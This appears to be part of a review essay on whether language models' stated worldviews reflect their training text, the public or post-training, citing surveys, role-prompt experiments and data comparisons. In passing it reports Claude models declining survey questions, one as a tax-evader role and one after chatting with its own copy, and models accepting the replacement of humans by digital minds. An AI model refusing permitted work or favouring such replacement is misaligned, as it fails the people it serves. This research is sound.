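In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) found a related effect on which things are said to have minds, a plainly ontological question. They compared three small assistants from Meta and Google with versions that lacked the effects of safety training, and also surveyed 500 people. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated the minds of animals at 6.25 on average, compared with 4.04 for the assistants and 5.59 for the versions without those effects. Safety training had also made the assistants less likely to express belief in God,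 the supernatural and life after death.

Developers have good reasons to stop an assistant from claiming to be conscious, but doing so seems to have changed what it says about dogs as well. Safety training moved the models away from people's views on animals but closer to people's views on other natural things. For those, the assistants gave 2.26 and people gave 2.36, while the versions without the effects of safety training gave 4.33.

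### Giving a model a role

Users and companies can also change an assistant's apparent views without further training. Before the surveys, Lopez-Sola and colleagues told the model in one sentence that it was an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, or a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes.

These roles barely affected the four basic beliefs. The AI agent and the philosopher made no difference, and the two accountants made small ones. The tax evader rated the world as less good and less safe, but more alive. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 objected to playing the tax evader and would not complete that survey.)

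The roles had more effect on the second survey. The philosopher was more likely to say that reality has a spiritual dimension. The accountant was more likely to favour hierarchies, and both accountants were more likely to put human interests before those of other living things. The tax evader changed the most positions. An honest accountant has no obvious reason to differ from an AI agent about the standing of other species, so the model is probably drawing on an idea of what accountants are like. The experiment doesn't show whether that idea is accurate, because nobody compared the answers with those of real accountants or philosophers.

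Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the basic beliefs are stable dispositions, while the positions in the second survey depend more on the role. The survey formats could also explain some of the difference. In the first survey the model had to reply with one of six set phrases, but in the second it had to choose a position and justify it, which gives a role more room to influence the answer.

They also tried a 171-word prompt that described an outlook instead of a job. It drew on the contemplative ideas of mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality (roughly, that the division between self and world isn't ultimate) and boundless care. The prompt moderately raised the scores for "safe" and "alive", bringing them closer to the human averages, and shifted more than half of the positions in the second survey. Answers that nature is conscious, that truth is relative and that all behaviour is determined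 became more likely.

This result is less surprising than the accountant's, because the prompt more or less stated a worldview and the models then expressed it. A person given the same instructions might do the same out of politeness. Still, the result shows how easily a few sentences can change an assistant's answers about what exists, so it is risky to attribute those answers to the people who wrote the training text without knowing what else was in the context.

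Even a conversation without an assigned outlook had this effect. After two copies of a model had exchanged 60 messages with no set topic, the model scored higher on all four basic beliefs and was more likely to call nature conscious. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 questions of the second survey in a fresh conversation, but declined all of them after talking to its copy.

### Comparisons with the public

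*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) tested the matching claim by asking models questions from polls of the American public. A model scored 1 if its answers had the same distribution as the public's, and its score fell as more probability had to move, or move further, to make the two distributions match. Demographic groups scored 0.949 on average against the public as a whole, and the lowest-scoring group scored 0.865. OpenAI's davinci, an early base model, scored 0.791, which was lower than any of the groups. Models trained on human feedback were more like liberal, educated and wealthy people, and less like the public overall.

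Those models are now old, but more recent comparisons also find large gaps. Lopez-Sola and colleagues cite "AI models' values are very different from most people's", which *The Economist* published in June 2026. The magazine gave 25 leading models the World Values Survey, which covers social and cultural values in many countries.

The gaps vary by population. In *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026), the psychologist Mohammad Atari discusses a Harvard study that used the same survey and found that a model's answers were closest to those of Western societies. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) describes similar results for OpenAI's models on a questionnaire about moral values, and its subtitle indicates that the same is true of Chinese models.

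These results don't refute the claim that a model's text reflects its training authors' combined views, because those authors aren't a random sample of the public. A model that perfectly matched mostly English text would still look Western. We would expect Davinci's low score if its training text were unlike the public. A fair test has to compare a model with its training data.

### Comparisons with the training text

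Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, made that comparison for three open models whose training data hardly overlapped: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They took random samples of the training documents and used other language models to judge whether each one supported or opposed eight policies, such as limiting migration or expanding social welfare. The score for a policy was

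(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents in favour and O the number against. If 60 documents support a policy and 40 oppose it, the score is 0.2. They then asked the models about 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, collecting 2,160 answers to each.

The average correlation between a model's positions and those in its training data was 0.88. It was already 0.92 for the OLMo base model, so post-training didn't create the resemblance. For Pythia, which often failed to give a valid answer, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

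A model's answers can correlate highly with the documents without matching them. If three policies scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the documents and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in the model's answers, the correlation would be perfect. But on the third policy, the documents would be split 65 to 35 and the answers 95 to 5, so the model would have learned which side had more text but greatly exaggerated its majority.

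The result also doesn't show that each model learned its positions from its own data. The average correlation between the pre-training datasets was 0.96, so a model would probably resemble a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as closely as its own. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association, not a cause.

Political documents were rarer in OLMo's post-training data than in its pre-training data, at about 2.5 per cent against 5.4 per cent, but they were more one-sided. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about six to one in the example conversations, compared with roughly two to one in the pre-training data. Post-training pushed the model in the direction it already leaned, unlike the safety training that led models to attribute less mind to animals.

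*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with both training text and public opinion. The study used 32 US Supreme Court cases, each with survey answers from at least 1,500 Americans. In one case, the Court ruled that states couldn't ban religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic, and 54 per cent of the public agreed, including 77 per cent of Republicans and 29 per cent of Democrats. The researchers asked eight models about each case 30 times. They then searched five large collections of training text for documents on the same subject and had a model rate how far each document supported the ruling.

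The models' positions followed the training text closely but didn't correlate strongly with public opinion. This is the clearest support for the claim that models reflect how often views appear in text, rather than how many people hold them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because only the two OLMo models were trained on exactly the text that Xu and colleagues searched. For the other models with any documented training data, they had to search the nearest public equivalent.

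Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, studied how language models are affected when a government controls much of what people publish. They found text scripted by the Chinese state in models' training data. To test whether such text causes models to answer differently, they gave an open model extra training on it, and the model produced more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions. They also asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English, and the answers were more favourable in Chinese.

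The views in a training text may not be those of the person who typed it. A journalist who copies out an official statement adds to its weight in the training data without having to believe it. This effect could be large in languages with little text online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media account for as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur.

All these studies are about politics or values. People argue openly about abortion and taxes, so a researcher can search for documents that take a side. Hardly anyone writes an article for or against calling a glacier an object. A researcher would have to infer authors' views on that from how thousands of documents use the word "glacier".

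### Why models' answers are so alike

Assistants' answers seem to vary much less than people's. In the eight-model study, average scores for the basic beliefs differed less between models than between people. *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026), a small exploratory test with no human comparison, also found surprisingly similar answers across companies. Many models' answers were fairly accepting of a future in which digital minds replace biological humans, if it brought large enough gains in welfare. Most training authors probably don't hold this view, though nobody seems to have checked.

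Comparing the spread of models with the spread of people can mislead, however, because it treats each model as one person. If the matching claim is true, each model should behave like the whole population of authors. Eight models that matched the same population perfectly would have the same average score, with zero spread between them.

The spread between repeated runs has a similar problem. Suppose half of all authors score 5 on every statement about whether the world is alive and half score 0. The authors' averages would then have a standard deviation of 2.5. A model that matched them perfectly would in effect answer each statement as a newly chosen author, because each statement comes in a separate conversation. Its high and low scores would partly cancel over five statements, so its averages would have a standard deviation of only 2.5/√5, or about 1.1.

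Answers to single questions are a better guide. All eight models described political and economic systems as unjust in all ten runs, a total of 80 answers. If authors who think such systems are generally fair had written even a tenth of the relevant text, models that matched that text perfectly would have had only about a 0.02 per cent chance of never expressing that view (0.9⁸⁰). On this question, at least, the assistants' answers almost certainly covered a narrower range of opinion than their training text.

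Post-training is a likely reason, since keeping only the best of several answers turns a modest majority into near unanimity. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training on preferences made models' output less varied. They add that models from different companies aren't independent, because they are trained on much of the same text, and sometimes on one another's output, and go through similar post-training. Agreement between Claude and Grok that nature is conscious, or that it isn't, would therefore be weak evidence of how many training authors hold that view.
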